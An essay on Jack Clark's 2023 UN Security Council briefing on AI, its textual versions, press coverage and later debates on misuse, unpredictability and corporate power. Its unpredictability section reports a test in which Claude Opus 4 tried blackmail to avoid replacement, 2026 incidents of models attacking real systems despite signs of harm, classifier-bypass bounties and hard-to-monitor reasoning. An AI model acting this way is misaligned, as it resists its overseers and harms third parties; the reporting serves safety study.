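# Jack Clark's July 2023 briefing to the UN Security Council on AI

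## The meeting and what Clark told it

On 18 July 2023, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, briefed the United Nations Security Council at its first formal meeting on artificial intelligence. Clark warned that people can misuse AI systems and that the systems behave in ways their developers do not foresee. He argued that governments should not leave the development of AI to companies alone and should invest in testing it.

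The Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for maintaining international peace and security. Five of its fifteen members are permanent and hold a veto: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, in which every UN member state has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council can pass resolutions that bind all member states, which the Assembly generally cannot do. The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members, and the president has a good deal of say over what the Council discusses.

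### Why the Council met

The United Kingdom held the presidency in July 2023 and used it to put AI on the agenda. *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (Woodward, 2023) gave the other members a concept note, a short paper setting out the meeting's subject. The note lists hoped-for uses of AI, including monitoring ceasefires in real time, clearing mines more accurately and forecasting where people will flee. The dangers it lists include cyberattacks, disinformation and the design of weapons of mass destruction. It closes with three questions for members: how to promote safe and responsible development, how the UN could use AI in its own peace work, and how the Council could better watch for AI making conflicts worse. None of these questions is about the companies that build AI, which became Clark's main subject.

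The British government was running a wider campaign on AI. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview from an organisation that follows the Council's work, places the meeting in a sequence with a March white paper on regulating AI and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's announcement in June of an AI safety summit to be held that autumn. The UK government's press release on the day, *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation*, advertised both the summit and the British AI industry. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, chaired the meeting and told the Council about the summit in his speech.

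The meeting was the Council's first formal discussion of AI, though Cleverly called it the "first-ever discussion". China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, reminded the Council that China had hosted an Arria-formula meeting, an informal gathering of Council members, on emerging technologies in 2021. According to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on the Impact of Emerging Technologies* (2021), China organised the online meeting with Kenya and Mexico. It was scheduled for 17 May, and the programme covered AI, digital technology, biotechnology and new materials. Roberts, in *The UN Security Council Tackles Emerging Technologies*, noted that Russia did not attend and that no resolution would follow. She also described a split between states that think only governments should make technology policy and states that want companies, researchers and civil society involved. Much the same split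 appeared at the 2023 meeting.

### The briefers

The Council invites briefers to inform it, but they have no vote. The three at this meeting were António Guterres, the UN secretary-general; Yi Zeng, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who also co-directed a Chinese-British research centre on AI ethics; and Clark. Clark and Yi Zeng spoke by video.

By his own account, Clark covered computing as a journalist for publications such as Bloomberg Businessweek and The Register, then became policy director of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. At the time of the briefing, he was also a member of the US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee and wrote Import AI, a weekly newsletter on AI research.

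Clark spoke for Anthropic, one of the few firms whose power he was about to describe. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reports that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela founded the company in 2021 with other former OpenAI staff. By July 2023 it had raised $1.5 billion, including $300 million from Google, at a valuation of $4.1 billion, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic Opens Rival AI Chatbot To Public* (2023). A week before the briefing, Anthropic announced a new version of its chatbot and a public website for it in *Claude 2* (2023).

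### The speech

The UN Security Council's verbatim record, *9381st meeting* (2023), gives the speech in lightly edited form. Clark opened with his conclusion that "we cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private-sector actors." He said governments should come together and build state capacity, meaning the staff, skills and equipment a government needs to act on a matter itself. He also said they should make the development of powerful AI a shared undertaking of the whole society, because a small number of competing firms dictated it at the time.

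To explain why, Clark described research that DeepMind, a company in England, had published ten years earlier on teaching an AI system to play old computer games such as Space Invaders and Pong. By 2023, he told the Council, developers were using the same techniques to build systems that beat military pilots in simulated air combat, stabilise the plasma in fusion reactors and design components of computer chips. In computer vision, scientists could once produce only basic image classifiers and crude, pixelated pictures, but by 2023 industry was using the technology to inspect goods on production lines and analyse satellite imagery.

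Companies built the AI systems that were drawing attention in 2023 (ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude). Clark expected companies to keep defining the technology because they had the computers, data and capital. He thought this would bring huge benefits but also threats to peace and security. He said the threats came from the systems' potential for misuse and their unpredictability, and added that relying on so few developers made the situation fragile.

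As an example of misuse, Clark said that a system that helps scientists understand biology may also help someone make biological weapons. To illustrate unpredictability, he compared AI developers to people building engines without the science of combustion. Users find applications for a system that its developers never anticipated, and after release it may show subtle faults that nobody caught during development. Clark concluded that states should think hard about how to hold developers accountable.

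Clark then asked his listeners to think of AI as a kind of human labour that people can buy and sell at the speed of a computer, and that only companies produce. He said that whoever sells such labour gains political influence. He asked who should have access to an "artificial expert", who should be allowed to make and sell one, and which kinds governments should permit. He called these huge questions and did not answer them.

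Clark's practical proposal was to test AI systems. People go through rigorous evaluation for critical jobs, from the emergency services to the military, and he asked why AI should not. He was encouraged that the European Union, China, the United States and the United Kingdom all included evaluations, tests that measure whether an AI system has a given capability or flaw, in their plans for AI. But there were no standards, or even best practices, for testing frontier systems (those among the most capable of their time) for discrimination, misuse or safety. Governments therefore struggled to write rules that would hold developers accountable, and the companies knew more than the officials they dealt with. Clark ended by warning that any approach to regulation without measurement would fail. Without investment in evaluation, he said, the world risked regulatory capture, in which regulation serves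 the regulated firms instead of the public.

Clark asked very little of the Security Council itself. He proposed no resolution, treaty or UN agency, and most of what he wanted was work that governments could begin in their own countries. He did not discuss autonomous weapons, which most of the other speakers raised.

### Two versions of the text

Clark published a version of the speech on his website as *AI Safety and Corporate Power*. He estimated that it differed from what he said by about 20 words, with "no real changes of substance." The changes to his sentences about fighter pilots and the yearly arrival of new systems alone exceed that count. Most of the changes are trivial, but a few are not. A third version, the machine-made transcript in the Diplo Foundation's *UNSC meeting*, helps show where those came from.

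| Subject | Clark's published text | UN record | Diplo Foundation transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| How useful testing is | "the most useful thing we can work on" | "a useful thing that we can do" | "the useful things we can do" |
| How well people understand AI | "we do not fully understand these systems" | "we do not understand its systems" | "we do not understand these systems" |
| What governments should do | "it would make sense" for them to "find ways to invest" | "so that the Governments of the world can invest in the area" | "so the governments of the world should invest in this area" |

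The wording on testing matters because Clark's published text ranks testing above everything else, while the UN record presents it as one good idea among others. Clark seems to have used a plural when he spoke. The Associated Press story *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (ClickOrlando, 2023) also quotes him with a plural verb, "are to work on," but the words just before it, "the most useful things," are the reporter's. The transcript has no "most", but it was made by software that turned Anthropic into "AnthropX", so it is poor evidence on a single word. Only the recording, UN Web TV's *Artificial Intelligence*, could settle whether he also ranked testing first when he spoke.

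The word "fully" is missing from both the UN record and the transcript, so Clark probably dropped it as he spoke. Without it, the statement describes complete rather than partial ignorance, which is a stronger claim than he had written.

The UN's editors appear to have changed the sentence about investment. In the transcript, Clark tells governments they should invest in testing, which is blunter than his published text. In the UN record, the same sentence only describes something that other policies make possible. A diplomat who had only the official record would have to infer the plainest request in the speech from Clark's closing warning about what happens "if we do not invest."

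Clark lists regulatory capture, compromised global security and a future in the hands of a few companies as three separate dangers. The UN record has no comma after "capture", so there the sentence means that regulatory capture causes the other two.

### What the others said

Guterres spoke before Clark and shared much of his diagnosis. He told the Council that the private sector's leading role in AI had few parallels in other strategic technologies, and that governments had a "huge skills gap." In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls for a new UN body and named the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's civil aviation agency and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as models. These bodies do quite different work, from inspecting nuclear sites (the atomic agency) to reviewing research (the climate panel).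 The new body would support countries and administer whatever monitoring they agreed on. As a start, he was convening an advisory board, due to report on the options by the end of the year.

Yi Zeng proposed something smaller, a Security Council working group on AI for peace and security, arguing that experts would find it easier to agree. He also differed from Clark, who had described AI as a form of labour. He said that generative AI processes information without real understanding and that people should never trust it to replace human decision-making. He nevertheless saw a risk of human extinction from AI in both the near and the long term.

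All fifteen members spoke, and most of those who mentioned Clark only thanked him. The exception was Switzerland's ambassador, Pascale Baeriswyl, who called for a common framework shared by governments, businesses, civil society and research organisations, and said that Clark had made the need for it very clear. This was a generous reading of Clark, who had asked for shared development and for tests, whereas Baeriswyl went on to describe a framework of international law.

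China's position on testing was the closest to Clark's, though Zhang did not mention him when discussing it. Zhang asked for stronger "detection and evaluation of the entire life cycle of AI," and for humankind to keep the ability to press a pause button at critical moments. He said leading technology companies should avoid developing risky technologies that may have serious consequences. He also complained about developed countries that form "exclusive small clubs" and obstruct the technological progress of others. The United States emphasized voluntary measures, including risk guidelines from its standards institute and a White House meeting with leading AI companies that May.

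Several members doubted that the Council should be handling the subject. Dmitry Polyanskiy of Russia said that the choice of the chamber was "not obvious" and that the supposed link between AI and threats to peace was somewhat artificial. He said an AI system had agreed with him, but the answer he read out listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation as threats. Russia opposed any supranational oversight of AI, but Polyanskiy complained that governments had consistently lagged behind the private sector and wanted states to lead in developing regulation, a position close to Clark's opening line. His example of a Russian achievement was a legally non-binding code of ethics that the country's large technology companies had drawn up.

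Brazil's Sérgio França Danese objected more carefully. He opened with a paragraph that ChatGPT had written, then argued that AI is mostly a civilian technology and that treating it mainly as a security matter would be premature. He preferred the General Assembly for any long-term discussion. Ghana also wanted the wider UN membership to work out the principles, while Malta and Albania saw a role for the Council.

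Members also disagreed about the rules themselves. Ecuador wanted a legally binding international framework. The United Arab Emirates wanted common rules "before it is too late" but warned against overregulation, which it feared would hold back research in emerging economies. Mozambique would negotiate a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI poses an existential risk. The United Nations' press summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, omits this condition and presents Mozambique's delegate as speaking as if the evidence already existed.

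The meeting was a briefing, and the Council adopted no decision. The UN record contains no draft resolution or vote, and the meeting ended at 12.15 p.m. The Council's record shows that the United States convened another meeting on AI in December 2024, and the Council returned to the subject in September 2025. Guterres told the 2025 meeting, according to a UN transcript, that the General Assembly had set up an independent scientific panel on AI and an annual global dialogue the month before. These new institutions came from outside the Council, so Brazil and Ghana largely got their way on the choice of forum. The first dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, where delegates had a report from the panel's 40 experts. According to the Miami Herald, the dialogue was meant for discussion and not to produce a treaty.

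## The warning about misuse and unpredictable behaviour

Clark warned that AI systems could be misused and also argued that they are unpredictable. He based the second point on three claims that are easy to confuse: developers do not understand the systems, users find unplanned applications, and faults appear after release. Each claim needs its own evidence, because developers might know little about how a system works even though it behaves well, or understand a system thoroughly and still miss a fault in it.

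### Biological weapons and other misuse

Clark was cautious about his example of misuse, biological weapons. In the UN record, he said only that a system useful for biology "may" also help to make them. He did not say that anyone had tried this or how likely it was. The argument depends on the overlap between useful and dangerous knowledge. Much of what a researcher needs to study a disease would also help someone spread it, so it is hard to build a system that has only the useful knowledge.

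Two years later, Clark (2025) was blunter, telling a US House committee in *Testimony of Jack Clark* that "a good biologist can also make biological weapons." He divided the risks much as he had at the UN, into misuse and actions that a system's creators did not intend, but this time he included test results. On a set of Anthropic evaluations about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored about 50 points out of 100 and the newer Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. An updated model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, scored only about 22. But it refused just 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12, or about half.

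These figures date from June 2025 and come from a company testing its own models and a competitor's. Clark presented them while asking Congress for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would hold back that competitor. The figures measure performance on test tasks, but someone building a weapon would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and his testimony includes no estimate of how much a model would help them.

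Clark told the committee that careful testing and controls can mitigate the danger. Anthropic was still working on such controls in 2026. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, between April and September the company offered rewards to outsiders who could get past its biological-weapons classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests. It also built an automated system to search for ways past them. The company evidently took the risk seriously, though this work is little evidence of how dangerous its models would be without the filters. One company's filters also can't prevent the misuse of a capable, unfiltered model from another company.

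Evidence of actual misuse is clearer in computer security, which Clark did not use as an example at the UN. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune.

### Where the idea of unpredictability came from

Much of the warning about unpredictability was already in a paper that Clark had co-written at Anthropic more than a year before the speech. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) argued that large AI models are predictable in general but unpredictable in specific ways.

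A model's overall error in predicting text falls smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Researchers describe this relationship with a formula called a scaling law. A company can therefore estimate what a larger model will cost and roughly how much better it will be on average. Ganguli and colleagues thought this would keep companies investing, even though nobody could predict which specific abilities a larger model would have.

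The simplest example Ganguli and colleagues gave is adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. At 13 billion parameters the figure was 8%, and at 175 billion it was 80%. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have had little reason to expect the large one to do arithmetic. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than a particular day.

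They also argued that developers cannot try every input, so whole areas of ability may stay hidden until someone asks the right question. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, for example, found ways to make it discuss any subject they liked. The researchers also ran an experiment in which they asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a use they opposed. The largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% achieved by COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool. Like COMPAS, whose scores were already known to be racially biased, the model showed racial bias.

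Clark's speech follows this paper closely. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that people can adapt models for purposes "not anticipated by their creators", and Clark told the Council about uses "not anticipated by their developers." They also warned of safety problems discovered only after release, and complained that there were no standards for safe deployment. They wrote less about Clark's remaining claim, that developers do not understand how the systems work.

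### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, used the word "emergent" for abilities that appear in these sudden jumps. Larger models have them and smaller ones do not, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo published their objection, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, in April 2023, nearly three months before Clark spoke. They argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and the scorer gives a point only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right independently with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵, which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply, even if *p* rises steadily.

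| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

The middle column falls by the same amount each time, while the last column seems to show a new ability appearing. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors are not really independent, but they tested the idea on real models by giving the GPT-3 family multiplication and addition problems and scoring the same answers in two ways. The ability appeared suddenly under all-or-nothing scoring, but improved smoothly when they measured how far each answer was from the correct one. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under all-or-nothing scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, they found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified appeared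 under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

This is a good explanation of the arithmetic example, one of the best known. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, went much further in its article about the research, with a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". The experiments do not support such a broad claim. A smooth curve helps a forecaster only if someone has measured that ability in smaller models with a suitable score. All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes appropriate, since a program with one wrong line may not run at all.

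The objection also doesn't apply to the hidden abilities that Ganguli and colleagues described, because nobody plots performance on a task that nobody has thought of. Clark spoke to the Council about unforeseen uses and undetected faults, not sudden jumps, so Schaeffer and colleagues weakened part of the paper behind the speech but left most of the speech unaffected. The debate about the jumps has since turned to other explanations. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites work on whether these abilities are "just in-context learning", meaning that the model picks up a task from the instructions or examples in its prompt.

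### Do developers understand their systems?

Clark's comparison with building engines "without understanding the science of combustion" refers to how little developers understand about how their models work. They train a language model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and training produces a vast set of numbers that they can read but mostly cannot explain. The comparison is also partly reassuring, since engineers built useful steam engines long before anyone had a proper theory of heat, though they had no reliable way of knowing when an engine would fail.

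Interpretability is the field that tries to supply the missing science. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that could produce useful results within about 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful, and Anthropic uses them in its monitoring, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

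Lindsey gives another reason for the change, which suggests that an easy way to learn about models is becoming less useful. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

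Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar shift. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes it as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, the basic units of a network, in models with up to trillions of parameters. Researchers had lost hope of this partly because some neurons seemed to do unrelated jobs. A famous one in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames most of this on ordinary flaws in early models and weak research tools. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one early image model made sense, but nearly all of them did after routine design improvements. Cammarata calls the argument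 a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, researchers would need to know more than what each neuron responds to in order to predict what the whole system will do.

In his published text, Clark wrote that developers do not "fully" understand their systems, which is still true at the end of 2026. The version in the UN record lacks the word "fully" and is too strong.

### Unintended actions

At the UN, Clark had talked about unplanned uses and subtle faults under the second heading. In his 2025 testimony he instead talked about "accident risks", in which a system does things its creators did not intend. His example was a test in which Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that it would soon be replaced. In some runs it tried to blackmail the executive responsible. Clark acknowledged that this was an extreme experiment and that nobody had yet seen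 such behaviour in the real world. He also told the committee that the United States could manage this kind of risk at home but not in China.

In 2026, American models acted against real people and organisations during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during exercises. Testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

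Anthropic at first treated these incidents largely as operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it later changed its mind. In the case that worried it most, involving Claude Mythos 5, researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reasoning towards the answer that let it continue. It could not find a single root cause in training.

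The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier systems, had a similar experience in July. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that it ran one security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs by Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. The institute said the activity was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate", according to Cyber Daily.

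Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

There are good reasons not to read too much into this. The testers had asked the models to attack something and had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity, and AISI had set up its task incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Still, the people involved did not anticipate it, even though they were specialists whose job was to anticipate dangerous behaviour. This is strong evidence for the general claim that AI systems do things their developers did not foresee.

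The incidents are weaker evidence for Clark's narrower claim about faults that appear after release, because they all happened during tests. They do show how testing could miss such a fault. Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It found one of its four incidents, from January 2026, only in August, after an earlier search had missed it. The Anthropic alignment team's web page, *Alignment*, also lists an October report on unintended actions that staff saw while using Claude internally, which is closer to normal use than a test is. For a fault that reached the public, Ganguli and colleagues used the older and cruder example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that produced hateful language after its release.

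Testers are better at finding a behaviour once they know to look for it. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI checked it for the same kind of behaviour in a fully simulated setting, where it could do no damage. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Anthropic's newer models have improved but still have the fault. In its recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

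## The warning about company control, and how the press reported it

Clark's other warning was about who owns AI systems, and it would apply even if every system did exactly what its developers intended. He made the steps of the argument at different points in the speech: only companies have the means to build powerful AI, AI works like labour, selling that labour brings political influence, and governments that know less than the sellers risk regulatory capture.

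### Who builds AI

Clark presented the first step to the Council as recent history, but he had also helped publish the figures behind it. In April 2023 he was co-director of Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*. He and his co-director, Ray Perrault, wrote in the foreword that "a small set of private sector actors" increasingly defined AI.

Universities released most of the significant machine-learning systems until 2014, according to Stanford HAI. In 2022 companies released 32 of the 38 systems on its list, and universities released three. Rising training costs explain much of the change. Google's 2022 language model PaLM cost an estimated $8 million to train, about 160 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-2 had cost three years earlier.

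The companies' share has since risen. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models for 2025, of which companies made 87 (92%) and universities one. OpenAI made 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic seven.

Both editions use data from Epoch AI, a research group that picks the models by hand for reasons such as technical advances or frequent citation. Epoch keeps adding older models to its database, and the 2026 edition lists 91 models for 2022, up from 38 in the earlier edition. Some of the rise from 84% to 92% may therefore come from changes to the list, though companies account for a large majority of the models in both editions.

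These figures are better evidence that companies develop AI than that only a handful of them do. Clark moved back and forth between these two claims, and the second needs different evidence. Companies also build nearly all the world's cars, but they compete hard to sell them. At least 15 companies, from the United States, China and South Korea, made notable models in 2025. Many of those models had open weights, meaning anyone could download and run them.

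The evidence of concentration is stronger further down the supply chain, which Clark did not discuss. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

### AI as labour

The labour comparison turns a fact about an industry into a claim about political power. Clark said that selling such labour gave companies "immense political leverage", but he didn't explain how. An employment agency also sells labour, but it has little power over its clients because they can go to another agency. An AI company's influence would likewise depend on how many rivals it had and how easily customers could switch. If many companies sold much the same labour, competition would push the price down and most of the benefit would go to the buyers.

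Clark's wording makes this harder to settle. He told the Council that one narrow class of actors was developing AI labour, then shortly afterwards that "anyone who has enough money and data" could now easily create an artificial expert. The two statements are compatible only if very few people have enough money and data. Very few had enough to build the most capable systems, but a much smaller firm could build an expert in one narrow field.

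Clark left out a better reason to worry. An AI company can change or withdraw every copy of a model that it runs for its customers, whereas human workers can refuse an order, quit or vote, and no employer controls all the workers in an economy. A country that relied on one or two such companies for much of its skilled work would have to take their wishes seriously, even if they never made a threat.

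Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended a milder version of the argument in August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that he said AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing. Amodei thought open models only partly solved this, since they need computers too. But he said that expecting some concentration was very different from expecting only one or a few companies to exist.

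### What governments would share

Clark concluded that governments should not leave AI development "solely" to companies. This was a weaker demand than it sounded, because it would be met if companies kept building every system and governments paid for some of the testing. He went on to propose something close to that.

He also called for a "shared endeavour across all parts of society" but never defined the phrase, and its vagueness made it easy to agree with. It could mean public computers for university researchers, a state-owned laboratory, licences for developers or a public vote on the rules, and these would give power to quite different people.

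Clark also did not warn the Council about what governments might do with powerful AI. The American delegate, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, did, saying that no state should use it to censor or repress people. Clark applied his argument against concentrated power only to companies, but it should apply to states too. If selling artificial labour brings political leverage, a government that controlled the same labour would have that leverage as well as its police and army.

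Clark made his bluntest statement on the subject outside the briefing, in a note above the published text. He wrote that many people in AI policy and safety treat safety as a higher priority than the concentration of power, but that he thought the two were linked. He argued that if developers fully solved safety and nobody solved the concentration of power, society would become so unstable that "the fact you solved safety may not mean much". He acknowledged that the position was somewhat controversial and promised to write more about it.

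Testing can show whether a model helps with a biological weapon, and it can reduce the companies' information advantage, but it can't change who owns the model or the computers. Yet Clark ended the speech by saying that if the world rose to the challenge of testing, it could ensure a balance of power between developers and citizens. By the standard in his note, he had offered a remedy for one of the two problems and only a small part of a remedy for the other.

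The information advantage is easier to document. According to Stanford HAI, the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 did not release their training code. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of some of their largest models. Three years after Clark made his complaint, it therefore applies to his own company, Anthropic.

### What the press reported

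Most people who heard about the speech learned of it from news agencies, which had to choose a few sentences from a meeting with eighteen speakers. The Associated Press (AP) story, which ClickOrlando carried, opened with Clark, an AI executive, telling the Council that the big technology companies "can't be trusted to guarantee the safety" of systems that nobody yet understands.

That phrase is AP's and appears in neither the UN record nor Clark's published text. Clark used the word "trust" once, when he said that good evaluations would let companies earn it. AP's paraphrase has some basis, since someone who wants governments to check a company's work evidently doesn't think its word is enough. But it changes his reason. On safety, Clark argued that developers, however honest, do not understand their systems well enough to know what they will do. Readers of the AP story could easily have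 concluded that he was accusing his competitors of bad faith.

The rest of the story is more faithful. AP reported that companies have the computers, data and capital, quoted Clark's phrase about "a narrow set of actors" and gave several paragraphs to testing. It left out the labour comparison and the sentence Clark called his main takeaway. Some readers got a shorter AP version with only three sentences: the line about trust, a call for the world to prevent misuse and a line on testing.

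By contrast, the Reuters report, which ran as Inquirer's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023), opens with China, which did not want AI to become a "runaway horse", and the United States, which warned against using it for repression. It names Clark as one of the briefers but does not quote him. This was a reasonable way to cover the Security Council, where only states vote, and Reuters also reported Russia's doubts about the forum, which AP omitted. But the report left out the question of company power. Newspapers in several countries relied on the Reuters text, including Pakistan's The Express Tribune, in *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks*, and their readers would not have learned that anyone had raised the question.

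Two American broadcasters did quote Clark's main takeaway. Fung's article for CNN, *UN Secretary General embraces calls for a new UN agency on AI*, put it near the end, after Guterres, Cleverly and the dispute between China and the United States. Fung also misquoted Clark as asking governments to develop "safe capacity" instead of "state capacity". The phrases sound alike, but the mistake turns a specific request into a vague appeal for safety. Glenn (2023) similarly described Clark as asking governments to come together to create safe AI, in *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023*, a summary for the Millennium Project, a futures research group.

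VOA's *UN Security Council Debates Virtues, Failings of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quoted the sentence accurately and in full. Under the subheading "AI as human labor", it then reported Yi Zeng's statement that AI should never pretend to be human, which it introduced as "a similar sentiment" to Clark's. The story omits Clark's own comparison.

None of these reports explained the labour comparison, so they left out Clark's reason for thinking that company control was a political problem as well as a safety problem. AP's readers learned that companies might be careless, and readers of CNN and VOA learned that governments should be involved. The United Nations press summary also quoted the main takeaway, but then went straight to evaluation systems, as though better tests would be enough to settle who controls AI.

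### Two meanings of regulatory capture

The AP story also reported an early objection to Clark's position. Sam Altman of OpenAI and other executives had called for regulation too, and sceptics thought that rules could favour wealthy companies that had started early, because smaller rivals might be unable to afford to make their models comply.

Both Clark and these sceptics feared regulatory capture, but they meant different things by it. Clark feared that officials would know too little. If only the companies can say what their systems do, the companies will in practice write the rules, and the rules will be too weak. That is a reason to give governments more staff and better tests. The sceptics feared that companies would seek strict rules because their rivals would find them harder to meet, which is a reason to keep the rules light or exempt small firms. A government could have both problems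 at once, for example if it made every developer pass an expensive test that the largest developers had designed.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the second accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. He wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). He also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. Sacks was answering Clark personally. Lee reported in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025) that Clark had shared an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", about how he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading.

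Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The dispute seems to have been about SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to disclose more about their work and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly before it passed. Clark said the company would have preferred a single federal standard, but Congress had not produced one. He argued that simple rules, with thresholds to protect startups, could help the whole industry, and compared them to the labels on food and medicine.

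This is a good answer to the complaint about startups, because a law that binds Anthropic and exempts small firms is a poor way to crush them. It is a weaker answer for a company just above the threshold, which has to meet the same requirements as Anthropic with less money and fewer staff.

Amodei gave a fuller version of the same reply in August 2026. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker had cited people he trusted as saying that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense". Kahn reports that Amodei wrote a long post saying that the company tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier developers and favour their smaller competitors. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or applied only to the most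 advanced models. He wrote that whether regulation restrained or helped companies depended on the regulation.

Sacks replied that any regulator would become a "DMV for AI", where models would wait for approval while China's developers carried on. DMVs are the American state offices that license drivers, and they are notorious for their queues. This differs from his earlier objection, because a queue for frontier models would delay Anthropic as much as anyone. Sacks also wrote that Amodei considered frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while he himself considered it "too powerful to centralize". He therefore shares the fear of concentrated power that Clark described at the UN, but he expects regulation to increase that concentration, while Clark expected a lack of informed regulation to do so.

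Kahn sided mostly with Amodei. He pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, even though large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weaker evidence about frontier AI, where the cost of computing already keeps most would-be competitors out and the added cost of following rules might matter more.

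### Whether the warnings serve Anthropic

The suspicion of self-interest returned in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were saying that their most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. In an AP report published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts, analysts and former government evaluators said the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. The second aim is regulatory capture in Clark's sense, and this time the suspicion extended to his own company, Anthropic.

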